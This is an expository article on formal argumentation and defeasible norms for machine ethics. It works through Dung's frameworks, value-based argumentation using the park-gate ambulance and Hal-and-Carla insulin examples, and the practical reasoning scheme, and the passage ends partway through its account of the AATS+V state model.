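# Formal argumentation and defeasible norms for ethical reasoning in machines

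## What are formal argumentation and defeasible norms, and why use them for machine ethics?

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence and logic in which a program represents reasoning as a collection of arguments, records which ones conflict, and computes which can be accepted together. Defeasible norms are conditional rules about what someone ought to do that apply by default but allow exceptions. Both have roots in work on commonsense reasoning, logic programming and law. Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to get machines to act acceptably, use them because moral considerations often conflict and because people can read and dispute the program's reasons.

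### The park and the ambulance

A sign at the gate of a park forbids vehicles. Someone inside has collapsed, and an ambulance pulls up.

The rule on the sign comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it in 1958 to argue that rules have a core of plain applications (an ordinary car) surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a military truck in perfect working order that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls Hart's rule the most famous hypothetical in the common law world, but points out that a truck fixed to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, in which case the rule would not apply and there would be no conflict. The ambulance example avoids this problem because a moving ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so the sign forbids it even though it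 ought to go in.

If a machine controls the gate and its programmers gave it only the rule on the sign, it will keep the ambulance out. Adding "except ambulances" fixes that case, but the machine would still turn away a fire engine, or a father driving a bleeding child to hospital by the only open road. It would also admit an ambulance crew taking a short cut on their lunch break. *No Vehicles in the Park* (Schlag, 1999) discusses some of the variations that lawyers have tested the rule against since Hart (truck, ambulance, stroller, wheelchair), and there is no reason to think that they will ever run out.

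Having to repeat exceptions across rules may be an even worse problem than the length of the list. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy attributes the ambulance exception to the social practice of giving and receiving instructions, not to the wording of this particular rule. A similar emergency would also excuse someone who had been told to fetch soupmeat. Schauer mentions a similar, older case, Samuel von Pufendorf's surgeon, who breaks a ban on drawing blood in the streets by performing an emergency operation. If exceptions had to be written into rules, programmers would have to repeat the emergency clause in every rule the machine follows. It would be much better to state "no vehicles" once and "attend to emergencies" once, with a method for working out what follows when both apply.

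People's judgements do not set a consistent standard for what that method should deliver. In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) found that moral purposes influenced how participants interpreted rules when conditions favoured spontaneous judgement, but that participants stayed closer to the text when conditions favoured analysis.

### Conclusions that new information can remove

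Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that if a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Γ, it still follows when any further premise ψ is added. New information can add conclusions but never remove them. This property suits mathematics but causes trouble in the gate example. From "every vehicle must stay out" and "this is a vehicle", classical logic derives "this must stay out", and no information about the patient can change that. Adding "this ambulance need not stay out" only produces a contradiction, from which classical logic can derive anything. Avoiding the contradiction requires rewriting the first premise to include its exceptions, which brings back the problem of listing them endlessly.

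Defeasible reasoning is nonmonotonic. The premise becomes "vehicles ordinarily must stay out", and it supports its conclusion only while there is no evidence to the contrary. When the machine learns that the vehicle is an ambulance answering a call, it withdraws the conclusion, although both original premises are still true. When it learns that the dispatcher has cancelled the call, it restores the conclusion. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, traces all reasoning with incomplete information to the simple idea that one can believe a defeasible statement only in the absence of evidence to the contrary. He contributed a precise account of what that absence means when there is also evidence against the contrary evidence.

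### Dung's argumentation frameworks

An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation specifying which arguments attack which. An argument normally consists of a conclusion and the premises and rules that support it, but Dung leaves out this internal structure, so a framework can be drawn as dots for arguments and arrows for attacks. In Dung's original version, an attack is only a logical conflict, and every attack succeeds. In later formalisms, whether an attack succeeds depends on a ranking, and a successful attack is called a defeat.

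A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S. S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible, so someone who accepted exactly those arguments could use them to answer every objection.

An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together, and Dung defines several sorts, which differ in how bold the reasoner is:

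- The **grounded** extension is the cautious one. Begin with the arguments that nothing attacks, add whatever those defend, and repeat until nothing changes. In symbols it is the least fixed point of the function F(S) = {A : S defends A}.
- A **preferred** extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A **stable** extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

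Three arguments bear on whether a vehicle at the gate may enter the park. Argument A is that the vehicle must stay out because the park is closed to vehicles. Argument B is that the closure does not apply because the vehicle is an ambulance answering an emergency. Argument C is that there is no emergency because the dispatcher has cancelled the call. B attacks A, and C attacks B.

The calculation of the grounded extension starts from the empty set. Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so {C} defends A and F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}. The admissible sets are ∅, {C} and {A, C}; {A} is not admissible because it does not defend itself against B, and {B} is not admissible because it does not defend itself against C. Since {A, C} contains the other admissible sets, it is the only preferred extension. It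 is also stable, because it attacks B, the only argument outside it. Without C, the same calculation returns {B}. A is therefore accepted on its own, rejected when B is added, and accepted again when C is added, a pattern that monotonic logic could not produce.

Two arguments can also attack each other. Argument D is that the ambulance should be let in because someone may die without treatment. Argument E is that it should be kept out because the city promised residents that no vehicle would enter. Each argument has an attacker that the empty set does not attack, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But {D} and {E} are each admissible, because each argument attacks its own attacker. Both sets are also preferred and stable. Dung's example of this pattern is the "Nixon diamond". Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker,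 which suggests that he was.

| Framework | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| C attacks B, B attacks A | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| D and E attack each other | ∅ | {D} and {E} | {D} and {E} |
| One argument attacks itself | ∅ | ∅ | none |

The last row gives Dung's proof that preferred and stable extensions can differ. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, which may be the empty set, but some frameworks have no stable extension.

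Few people would consider D and E evenly matched, but the framework returns a tie because its arrows are unweighted. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, observe more generally that in a dilemma the grounded approach accepts neither side, while the preferred approach permits either but gives no reason to choose. This is awkward for a gate, which is either open or shut even when it reaches no conclusion.

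Sometimes a further argument breaks the tie. Dung opens with two people whose countries are at war, each blaming the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing recognition. Their arguments attack each other. Then one of them adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition, and the other does not reply. The grounded extension now contains both of that speaker's arguments. Dung sums up the principle with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". The result depends on which arguments people have put into the framework, and the mathematics does not check whether the accusation is true.

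### Norms, and the obligations that follow from them

Dung's framework gives arguments no internal structure, so that structure has to come from elsewhere. In ethics, an obvious source is a set of norms. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for a component that advises a machine on behalf of several stakeholders. The design represents every norm as a rule with a body (the conditions) and a head (what follows from them), and sorts norms into three kinds.

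A regulative norm makes something obligatory in a given situation. For example, if something is a vehicle, it must stay out of the park. A constitutive norm makes one fact count as another. A signature counts as a contract, for instance, provided that it is on a document stating the terms and not on a blank sheet. A permissive norm creates an exception to an obligation by permitting something. Professionals must keep their clients' confidences, for example, but may break them when a client is a threat to himself or others.

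The signature is a brute fact that the reasoner receives as input, while the contract is an institutional fact that exists only because a constitutive norm derives it. These terms also distinguish the two famous park cases. Whether Fuller's truck on a pedestal counts as a vehicle is a question about a constitutive norm. The ambulance certainly counts as a vehicle, so admitting it requires a permissive norm or a stronger obligation that overrides the ban.

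Intermediate concepts such as "contract" and "vehicle" also save work. Liao and colleagues compare their rules with a table in which each stakeholder fills in one row per situation. Anyone can complete such a table, but someone has to choose the situations beforehand and keep their number small.

A norm creates an obligation only when its condition is met. "If it is a vehicle, it must stay out" obliges nobody until a vehicle turns up. Detachment is the derivation of actual obligations from norms and the context, the set of brute facts from which the reasoning starts. In a logic without exceptions, detachment is simply the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". With exceptions, a norm may yield no obligation even when its condition is met. For the same reason, two conflicting norms do not by themselves make a moral dilemma, since a permission may remove one of the obligations. Liao and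 colleagues reserve the term "moral dilemma" for conflicts among the obligations finally derived, which appear as multiple extensions, as D and E did.

### Duties that other duties can outweigh

Philosophers had a model of such obligations well before logicians did. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident, or help its victims, by breaking the promise. Of course he should break it, but the reason needs explaining. On Ross's reading, Immanuel Kant held that he should not, because the duty to keep promises admits no exception for relieving distress, like the fixed prohibition at the gate. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that he should, because the only duty is to produce the most good and breaking the promise happens to produce more.

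Ross accepts neither. He argues against Moore and Rashdall by supposing that keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal amounts of good. He would still keep the promise without hesitation, so he thinks the promise must count for something apart from its results. He concludes that there are several duties, each with its own ground: keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and not injuring others. He thinks the duty not to injure others is more stringent than the duty to do good. He calls each a "prima facie" or "conditional" duty. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be one's actual duty if it were not also of some other kind that matters morally.

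He disliked his own label because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may prove false, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation. In the gate example, the reason for letting the ambulance in disappears if the dispatcher cancels the call. But when the call is genuine, the city's promise to the residents is as real as before, and the patient's need is more important. A formalism that treats every losing consideration as if it had never applied cannot distinguish these two cases.

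Ross says we find our actual duty by studying the situation until we form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing. Critics objected that this leaves no principle for deciding. He replied that his rivals must also rely on opinion when they compare one good, such as knowledge, with another, such as pleasure. That is a fair reply to rival philosophers, but it doesn't help a programmer, who has to replace the opinion with something definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes his principles as basic and defeasible, and adds that in his view nobody deduces what to do from them. A machine that computes its verdicts can therefore use Ross's structure of duties, but not his way of choosing between them.

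### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Even if all this is true of human duty, a machine may not need any of it. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an article for general readers by the philosopher James H. Moor, uses everyday examples to explain the usual distinction between kinds of ethical agent, which he set out in 2006. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and a warning device alerts a pilot who is too near the ground. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as adult humans, also have consciousness and free will. Moor thinks machine ethics can proceed without settling whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent.

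Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. For example, a gate that opens for any ambulance's transponder is plainly an implicit agent. If designers add a check for an open emergency call, then a check for pedestrians, then a way to decide between the two when they conflict, the gate at some point becomes a modest explicit agent.

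Implicit agents are simpler and easier to test, but Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, object to them on practical grounds. Designers of implicit agents secure good behaviour by removing the forbidden actions from the machine's options, which works in a limited environment that they can predict. On a public road or at a park gate, however, circumstances will arise in which the machine ought to break the rule, and a machine that cannot break it cannot adapt. Bench-Capon and Modgil also consider the Kantian complaint that doing right deserves no credit when one cannot do otherwise, but they are willing to set it aside because moral worth may not matter in a machine, and conformity may be enough. They add that a rule nobody can break is arguably not a norm at all, and is more like a rule of a game.

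### Two formalisms and their common promise

Value-based argumentation labels each argument with the value it promotes, which is a social or moral purpose such as life or privacy. An audience is a particular ranking of these values, and an attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. With prioritised defeasible norms, the rules themselves are ranked, and when the applicable rules conflict, the obligations that follow depend on which rules rank higher.

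Each corresponds to a point lawyers had already made about the park. Fuller insisted that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose, and a value is very nearly a purpose in that sense. The legal blog's emergency norm, which is separate from the park rule and can override any number of other norms, is a natural candidate for a high-ranking rule. If life outranks keeping promises, the tie between D and E is resolved in the patient's favour either way.

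Formal argumentation and defeasible norms take effort to write down, but they let people examine how a decision was reached. A resident who objects to the ambulance can ask which argument or norm prevailed, then dispute the facts (there was no emergency), the classification, or the ranking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's view that people who disagree about a decision usually differ over the applicable rule, the ends, the meaning of values, and the facts, rather than because someone has made a logical error. A formalism that represents these separately helps people identify what they disagree about. Because humans often disagree about ethics, Moor thinks that asking a robot to justify its decisions would be a more credible test than comparing its decisions with theirs. Liao and colleagues note that making norms public lets stakeholders scrutinize one another,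 and that explanations are fairly easy to generate from a graph of arguments.

A reason can still be bad even if everyone can read it. Both formalisms also remain vulnerable to unforeseen cases. One general norm about emergencies replaces a long list of exceptions like "except ambulances", which is a real gain, but someone has to think of that norm, and the gate has to detect an emergency when one happens. Liao and colleagues concede that their advisor covers only the sensitive situations that stakeholders predicted. They point out that the law has the same problem, and that legislators amend it when a new danger appears.

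## How does ranking values settle a conflict between moral arguments?

A resident who ranks keeping promises above life will want the park gate to stay shut, even to the ambulance. Value-based argumentation computes an answer for each ranking but does not determine which ranking is correct.

### From audiences to legal purposes

The idea comes from Perelman's work on persuasion. *The New Rhetoric*, which he wrote with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, argues that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on its audience. Perelman's background was in jurisprudence, where both sides may have sound arguments and the judge still has to choose. He thought judges choose by looking to the values the legislature wants to protect. He complained that logicians had studied only the kind of proof mathematicians use, and said they should supplement it with a theory of argumentation.

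*The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) describes how this idea reached computer science. Floriana Grasso and colleagues used Perelman's ideas in research on argument for health promotion, and their work influenced the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon. The other influence came from legal programs that compared court cases by their factors. These programs often found factors favouring each side and had no basis for choosing between them. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed choosing the decision that better serves the purposes of the law.

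One of their examples is *Pierson v Post*, an 1805 New York case. Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it with a fence rail and carried it off. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent the central dispute as two arguments that attack each other. One is that pursuit alone does not give possession, a rule that keeps the law clear. The other is that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, a rule that encourages the useful activity of hunting vermin. Dung's framework produces a tie here, as it did for the ambulance and the promise. The court preferred clarity, so Pierson won, while the minority opinion rested on the usefulness of hunting.

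### Bench-Capon's definition

Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, gave the first formal version in 2002, and he added audiences explicitly in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). A value-based argumentation framework is a 5-tuple (AR, attacks, V, val, P):

- AR is a finite set of arguments.
- attacks is a relation on AR, as in Dung's framework, except that no argument may attack itself.
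- V is a non-empty set of values.
- val is a function that maps each argument to one member of V, the value that accepting the argument promotes or defends.
- P is the set of possible audiences, each with its own ranking of V.

Write v >ₐ w when audience a prefers value v to value w. No value may outrank itself, two values may not outrank each other, and if v outranks w and w outranks u, then v outranks u. The central definition is then:

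A defeats B for audience a if and only if A attacks B and it is not the case that val(B) >ₐ val(A).

An attack therefore succeeds if the two arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. Deleting every attack that fails for an audience leaves an ordinary Dung framework, which determines what that audience accepts. Conflict-free sets, admissible sets and preferred extensions keep their definitions, with "defeats" in place of "attacks".

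Because a failed attack disappears, an audience can accept both an argument and its attacker. This comes close to Ross's idea that an outweighed duty is still a real feature of the situation. Other researchers have proposed that an argument strong enough to resist an attack should also defeat its attacker. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that this would erase the difference between refuted arguments and arguments that one must acknowledge but not follow. But their own framework preserves that difference only if the attack runs one way. In the park gate example, the two arguments attack each other, so an audience that ranks life first rejects the argument from the city's promise altogether. To keep the promise as a consideration that still counts, a designer would have to include only the promise argument's attack on the ambulance argument.

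### One answer for each audience

A cycle is a loop of attacks that leads from an argument back to itself. Cycles produce ties in Dung's framework, and also the cases in which no argument is acceptable. Bench-Capon proves that if a framework contains no cycle whose arguments all promote the same value, then each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty.

In the proof, each cycle contains at least two values, so at some point in it an argument with the value that the audience ranks lowest among them attacks an argument with a different value. The audience prefers the attacked argument's value, so the attack fails. Deleting such an attack from every cycle leaves a graph with no cycles.

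A finite graph without cycles always has at least one argument that nothing attacks. The procedure for finding the grounded extension starts by accepting all such arguments and continues until it has accepted or rejected every argument. It involves no choices, so it has only one result, which contains at least the unattacked arguments. The grounded and preferred extensions coincide, so a cautious reasoner and a bold one with the same ranking will agree.

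The proof assumes that the audience has ranked the values in each cycle, but Bench-Capon's definition does not require this. If the audience has not ranked two values, attacks between the arguments that promote them succeed, so an audience that cannot rank life against promises still has the original tie at the gate.

Excluding single-valued cycles is a more serious restriction, because in ethics these cycles seem to arise even when nobody has reasoned badly. If two patients need the only ambulance, the arguments for sending it to each of them attack each other, and both promote life, so ranking values can't settle the conflict. Bench-Capon considers the restriction minor. He regards an odd cycle in one value as a paradox and an even one as a dilemma that people should resolve before they argue about what to do, and he takes either as a sign of flawed reasoning.

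### Hal takes Carla's insulin

Both of Bench-Capon's papers analyse the same dispute, which he takes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman and the legal scholar George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that was not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he enters and uses some of her insulin. The dispute is about whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation.

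The 2003 version has eight arguments:

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hal is justified, because people may use others' property to save their lives | life | E |
| B | It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | property | A |
| C | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | property | B, F |
| D | Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty | life | C |
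| E | Poverty is no defence for theft | property | D |
| F | Hal is endangering Carla's life | life | A |
| G | Carla has plenty of insulin | fact | F, H |
| H | Carla does not have plenty of insulin | fact | G |

Bench-Capon adds the arguments in stages. With only A, B and C, nothing attacks C, and C defeats B because both promote property. With B defeated, both audiences accept A and C, whichever value they rank higher. Hal may therefore take the insulin but must compensate Carla, which is Coleman's view.

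Christie did not want to insist on compensation, so he introduced D, reasoning that if Hal would not have to pay when poor, he should not have to pay when he can afford it. For an audience that ranks life first, D defeats C. This leaves B with no successful attacker, but B's attack on A fails, so the audience accepts A, B and D. It agrees both that infringing property rights is wrong and that Hal was justified. For an audience that ranks property first, D's attack on C fails and C still defeats B, so that audience accepts A, C and D.

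Adding E closes a ring: A attacks E, E attacks D, D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. In Dung's framework, no argument in a ring with an odd number of arguments is acceptable. If life ranks first, E's attack on D and B's attack on A fail. A then defeats E and D defeats C, so A, B and D are acceptable. If property ranks first, A's attack on E and D's attack on C fail. C then defeats B and E defeats D, so A, C and E are acceptable.

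E does not persuade people who rank life first that Hal should pay, because they already disregard property-based attacks on D. Bench-Capon points out that persuading them requires an argument from life, such as F. F promotes the same value as A and so defeats it for the life-first audience, which now accepts B, D, E and F. For the property-first audience, C defeats F and A survives, so A, the argument for saving Hal's life, now persuades only people who rank life below property.

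G rests on a fact. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because rejecting a fact in favour of something one cares about is wishful thinking. G therefore defeats F for every audience, which reinstates A. If Carla's supply is uncertain, H also applies. G and H attack each other and both have the value "fact", so they form a single-valued cycle, and each audience gets two extensions, one for each belief about the insulin.

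| Arguments included | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C |
| A to D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| A to E | A, B, D | A, C, E |
| A to F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| A to G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |
| A to H, accepting G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |
| A to H, accepting H | B, D, E, F, H | A, C, E, H |

In the last row, Bench-Capon's printed list for the life-first audience omits E, but E belongs there under his definitions because only A attacks E, and F defeats A.

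### Arguments that every audience accepts

An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension of every audience, and subjectively acceptable if it belongs to some preferred extension of at least one audience. Bench-Capon calls an argument indefensible if no audience accepts it. When the arguments are A to E, A is objectively acceptable and the rest are only subjectively acceptable. Once G is available and undisputed, F is indefensible.

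Bench-Capon's main claim for the framework is that objective acceptance lets people persuade each other even if they will never agree about values. Someone who ranks property first can show an opponent who ranks life first that both of them are committed to A, although one thinks that A outweighs B and the other thinks that C defeats B.

Dung's framework gives different results. Given arguments A to E, it accepts none of them, although both audiences accept A. Given only A to D, it accepts B and D, although the property-first audience rejects B. Adding values can therefore overturn a result that was not a tie, as well as break ties.

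"Objectively acceptable" is a misleading name, because A loses the status when F is added and regains it when G is added, although nobody's values change. The 2002 version of the dispute shows how much depends on which arguments someone includes. It replaces B and C with a single compensation argument (property), that Hal is justified only if he replaces what he took. It attacks both the necessity argument (A) and the danger argument (F). The poverty argument (life) attacks the compensation argument. Two arguments attack the poverty argument. One is the theft argument (property), that starvation does not excuse theft, and the other is a new argument (life), that nobody should preserve their own life by endangering someone else's. The danger argument attacks the necessity argument, which attacks both the theft argument and the new one.

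If life comes first, the only attack on the danger argument fails, so the audience accepts that argument and rejects necessity. Rejecting necessity removes the only attack on the theft argument and the new argument. The new argument then defeats the poverty argument, so the audience also accepts compensation. If property comes first, the compensation argument defeats both necessity and danger, and the remaining results are the same. Both audiences therefore accept compensation, the theft argument and the ban on endangering others. Necessity is indefensible, although both audiences accepted it at most stages of the 2003 version. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it.

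Bench-Capon then supposes that Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, which removes the danger argument. The life-first audience now accepts necessity and poverty, while the property-first audience accepts the other three arguments. But other diabetics may depend on Carla's stock, and even if she has plenty, Hal could not have known that. Adding these considerations makes necessity indefensible again.

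Objective acceptance also depends on having few values. If every argument promoted a different value, some audience could always rank an attacker's value highest, and no attacked argument would be acceptable to everyone. Bench-Capon knows this and recommends using few values, often two.

### Does a ranking explain reasonable disagreement?

The philosopher John Searle held that perfectly rational people with perfect information would still disagree about what to do, because they may have different values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain this using what Searle called direction of fit. Beliefs have to fit the one actual world, so a question of fact has a right answer. When we decide what to do, we try to make the world fit our desires, and there are many possible futures we might prefer. For example, one person wants higher taxes to promote equality, and another wants lower taxes to promote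 enterprise. Each can accept that the other's policy would achieve its aim and that the result would be good.

A value-based framework represents this kind of disagreement exactly. The two people agree on which arguments are relevant and which arguments attack which, and neither has made an error. But how much the ranking explains varies from case to case. In *On the Bench-Capon Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, Frolov (2022) works through an eleven-step argument about vaccination. He labels every argument for vaccination with social safety and every argument against it with personal safety. The audience that ranks social safety first accepts all six arguments in favour, and the other audience accepts all five against. No argument is objectively acceptable. Here the ranking restates which side someone is on, whereas with Hal and Carla it has consequences that one could not guess from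 the verdict alone.

Hal and Carla's case has a different problem. Coleman and Christie, the real people who disagreed about it, seem to rank life and property the same way. In the 2002 paper, Bench-Capon describes Coleman's position as valuing life over property, which is also the ranking that yields Christie's conclusion. Coleman and Christie disagree about the poverty argument. Someone who ranks life first can still reject Christie's step from a Hal who cannot pay to a Hal who can, since nobody dies if a solvent Hal pays for the insulin afterwards. That is a disagreement about whether D attacks C, which Bench-Capon's model cannot represent because he assumes that the disputants agree on the arguments and the attacks. He also assumes that everyone accepts each value as worth promoting. The model therefore covers disagreement about the weight of values, which is only part of what Perelman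 had in mind.

The definitions also don't guarantee that a disagreement between audiences is reasonable. An audience is any permitted ranking of values, even one that puts property above human life. The set of audiences, P, may contain only some of the possible rankings, so a designer can leave out rankings like that one, and more arguments may then be acceptable to every remaining audience. But the designer has to justify the exclusion on grounds outside the definitions.

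The evidence so far is mostly against the idea that people reason this way. Bodanza and Freidin (2023), in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength*, ran four experiments, beginning with a version of the insulin case in which Martina, a diabetic, takes Carla's insulin. They gave 64 Argentine undergraduates four arguments and asked which values each promoted, how important the values were relative to each other, which arguments were incompatible, which defeated which, and which won. Across the experiments, participants tended to accept the arguments that promoted the values they held, whatever they thought about the attacks and defeats. Few accepted an argument regardless of how they ranked the values.

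Bodanza and Freidin stress that human reasoning is not a standard of correctness, so their results do not refute the framework as a guide to how people ought to reason. The results support Perelman's claim that values drive acceptance, but they also suggest that showing opponents that an argument is objectively acceptable may persuade fewer of them than Bench-Capon hoped.

### One fixed value for each argument

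The function val assigns each argument its value before the reasoning starts, and the framework gives no way to dispute the assignment. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, objects that real debates are often about which value an argument promotes. In his example, the VVD, the Dutch party closest to a free-market outlook, fiercely defended the tax deduction for mortgage interest, even though the deduction inflates house prices and so demotes the value of a free housing market. The party apparently defended it because it softens high tax rates for people on higher incomes. To follow the debate, one has to know which values the policy promotes as well as how the parties rank them.

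The label given to an argument can decide the verdict. In the insulin case, C attacks F on the ground that proper compensation would remove the danger to Carla. This is a claim about what would happen to her, and if Hal replaces the insulin in time, it is true whatever an audience values. But because C is labelled "property", the audience that ranks life first disregards the attack and concludes that Hal was not justified. Bench-Capon labelled G "fact" because it shows that the danger is not real, and C's attack on F has much the same purpose.

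The choice of values matters as much as their assignment to arguments. Bench-Capon gives Hal's survival and Carla's survival the same value, life, so the danger argument always defeats the necessity argument unless another argument has already defeated the danger argument. Suppose that the 2002 version instead had separate values for the taker's life (the necessity and poverty arguments) and the owner's life (the danger argument and the ban on endangering others). An audience that ranked the taker's life first, the owner's second and property last would accept necessity, poverty and danger, and reject the rest, so necessity would no longer be indefensible. This audience may seem selfish, and Bench-Capon concludes that Hal should not value his own life over Carla's, but using one value for both lives has already ruled out the contrary view. Frolov instead separates personal from social safety,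 which allows his selfish audience to reach a selfish conclusion.

Frolov acknowledges that verifying which value an argument promotes is a hard philosophical problem, and he sets it aside by simply listing the assignments. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply that identifying the relevant values is part of formulating the problem. Their reply is fair for a seminar exercise, where everyone can see the list and object to it, but less comforting when a machine has to act on a list somebody drew up in advance.

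Verheij proposes making the assignment of values to arguments open to debate. He translates value-based frameworks into DefLog, a logical language in which a sentence can state that one sentence supports or attacks another, and that statement can itself be supported or attacked. "Accepting this argument promotes life" becomes a sentence that a critic can challenge. A preference between values becomes a sentence that attacks the claim that one argument attacks another. On his three-argument example, the translation gives the same results as Bench-Capon's framework.

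Atkinson and Wyner describe a similar remedy for legal cases, in which a standard pattern of argument must establish that a decision promotes a value. Its premises are that a certain factor is present in the case, and that deciding for a party when that factor is present promotes the value. An opponent can deny either premise, and so contest the label without disputing the ranking. In the practical reasoning scheme, which generates arguments from a model of actions and their effects, an opponent can challenge the link between goal and value in the same way. Someone could then object that C concerns Carla's safety as well as her property. But val returns only one value for C, so representing both would require a framework that allows several values per argument.

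## How does a machine argue from values to an action, or to breaking a norm?

Bench-Capon wrote the insulin arguments, their values and the attacks between them by hand. Nobody can do that each time a vehicle arrives at a park gate, so the machine has to generate its own arguments from a description of the situation.

### The practical reasoning scheme

The method descends from Aristotle's practical syllogism, a pattern of reasoning that ends in an action. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) gives a modern example: someone has to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train would get them there in time, so they catch it. This is sensible but not deductively valid, because there may be a better train, or catching this one may have a terrible side effect. The philosopher Douglas Walton therefore treated the pattern as an argument scheme, a template for arguments that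 give a presumptive reason to act. The reason stands unless someone raises a good objection, and each scheme comes with a list of critical questions for finding objections.

Walton's scheme starts from an agent's goal but leaves out why the agent has it. Atkinson and her colleagues added the reason. In their version, an agent in circumstances R should do action A because A leads to circumstances S, in which goal G holds, and achieving G promotes value V.

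At the park gate, the circumstances (R) are that someone has collapsed and an ambulance is waiting outside. The action (A) is opening the gate. The resulting state (S) is everything that will then be true, including the tyre marks on the grass. The goal (G) is the part of S that matters, a paramedic beside the patient, and the value (V) is life. Separating these elements reveals different alternatives, since a crew on foot could achieve the goal without leaving tyre marks, and a bystander with a defibrillator might promote life without achieving the goal. People can also support the same action for the sake of different values, which Bench-Capon and Atkinson think is especially useful for reaching agreement.

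The value an action promotes sometimes depends on how it reaches a state. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give the example of travelling from Liverpool to a conference in Paris. The train and the plane both achieve the goal of being in Paris, but the train promotes comfort and the plane promotes speed. They therefore attach values to transitions between states.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, list sixteen critical questions, and add a seventeenth about what other agents will do. They assign each question to one of three stages of reasoning. The main ones, with possible objections to opening the gate, are:

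| Critical question | Objection at the gate | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | The call was a hoax | Epistemic |
| Will the other agents do their part? | The driver may wait for the police | Epistemic |
| Will the action have these consequences? | The ambulance is too wide for the path | Problem formulation |
| Will the consequences achieve the goal? | The patient is on an island in the lake | Problem formulation |
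| Does the goal promote the value? | The patient has only sprained an ankle | Problem formulation |
| Is there another way to achieve the goal? | The crew can carry a stretcher in | Option selection |
| Does a side effect demote the same value? | The path crosses a crowded playground | Option selection |
| Does a side effect demote another value? | The city promised residents that no vehicle would enter | Option selection |

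The remaining questions include whether the action is possible and whether the value is legitimate. The scheme also has a negative form, which gives a reason against an action because it would demote a value. The arguments and objections then go into a value-based framework, where an audience's ranking of values determines which attacks succeed.

### A state graph labelled with values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon wanted to replace the rather ad hoc generation of arguments with something a program could do. They borrowed a model that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had published in 2005, the action-based alternating transition system, or AATS. It is a graph of states connected by the actions of several agents. The version with values, AATS+V, is a tuple ⟨Q, q₀, Ag, Ac₁, …, Acₙ, ρ, τ, Φ, π, V, δ⟩, where:

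- Q is a finite, non-empty set of states, and q₀ is the initial state.
- Ag is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- Acᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i. No action belongs to two agents.
- ρ gives the preconditions. For each action α, ρ(α) is the set of states in which an agent can perform α.
- τ gives the transitions. If the agents perform joint action j in state q, the next state is τ(q, j). Some joint actions are impossible in some states, so τ is a partial function.
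- Φ is a set of atomic propositions, such as "the gate is open", and π(q) is the set of those that are true in state q.
- V is a set of values.
- δ labels the transitions. For two states and a value, δ(q, q′, v) is + if moving from q to q′ promotes v, − if it demotes v, and = if it does neither.

A joint action consists of one action from each agent, all performed at the same time. The agents need not cooperate; two cars that collide, for example, have performed a joint action.

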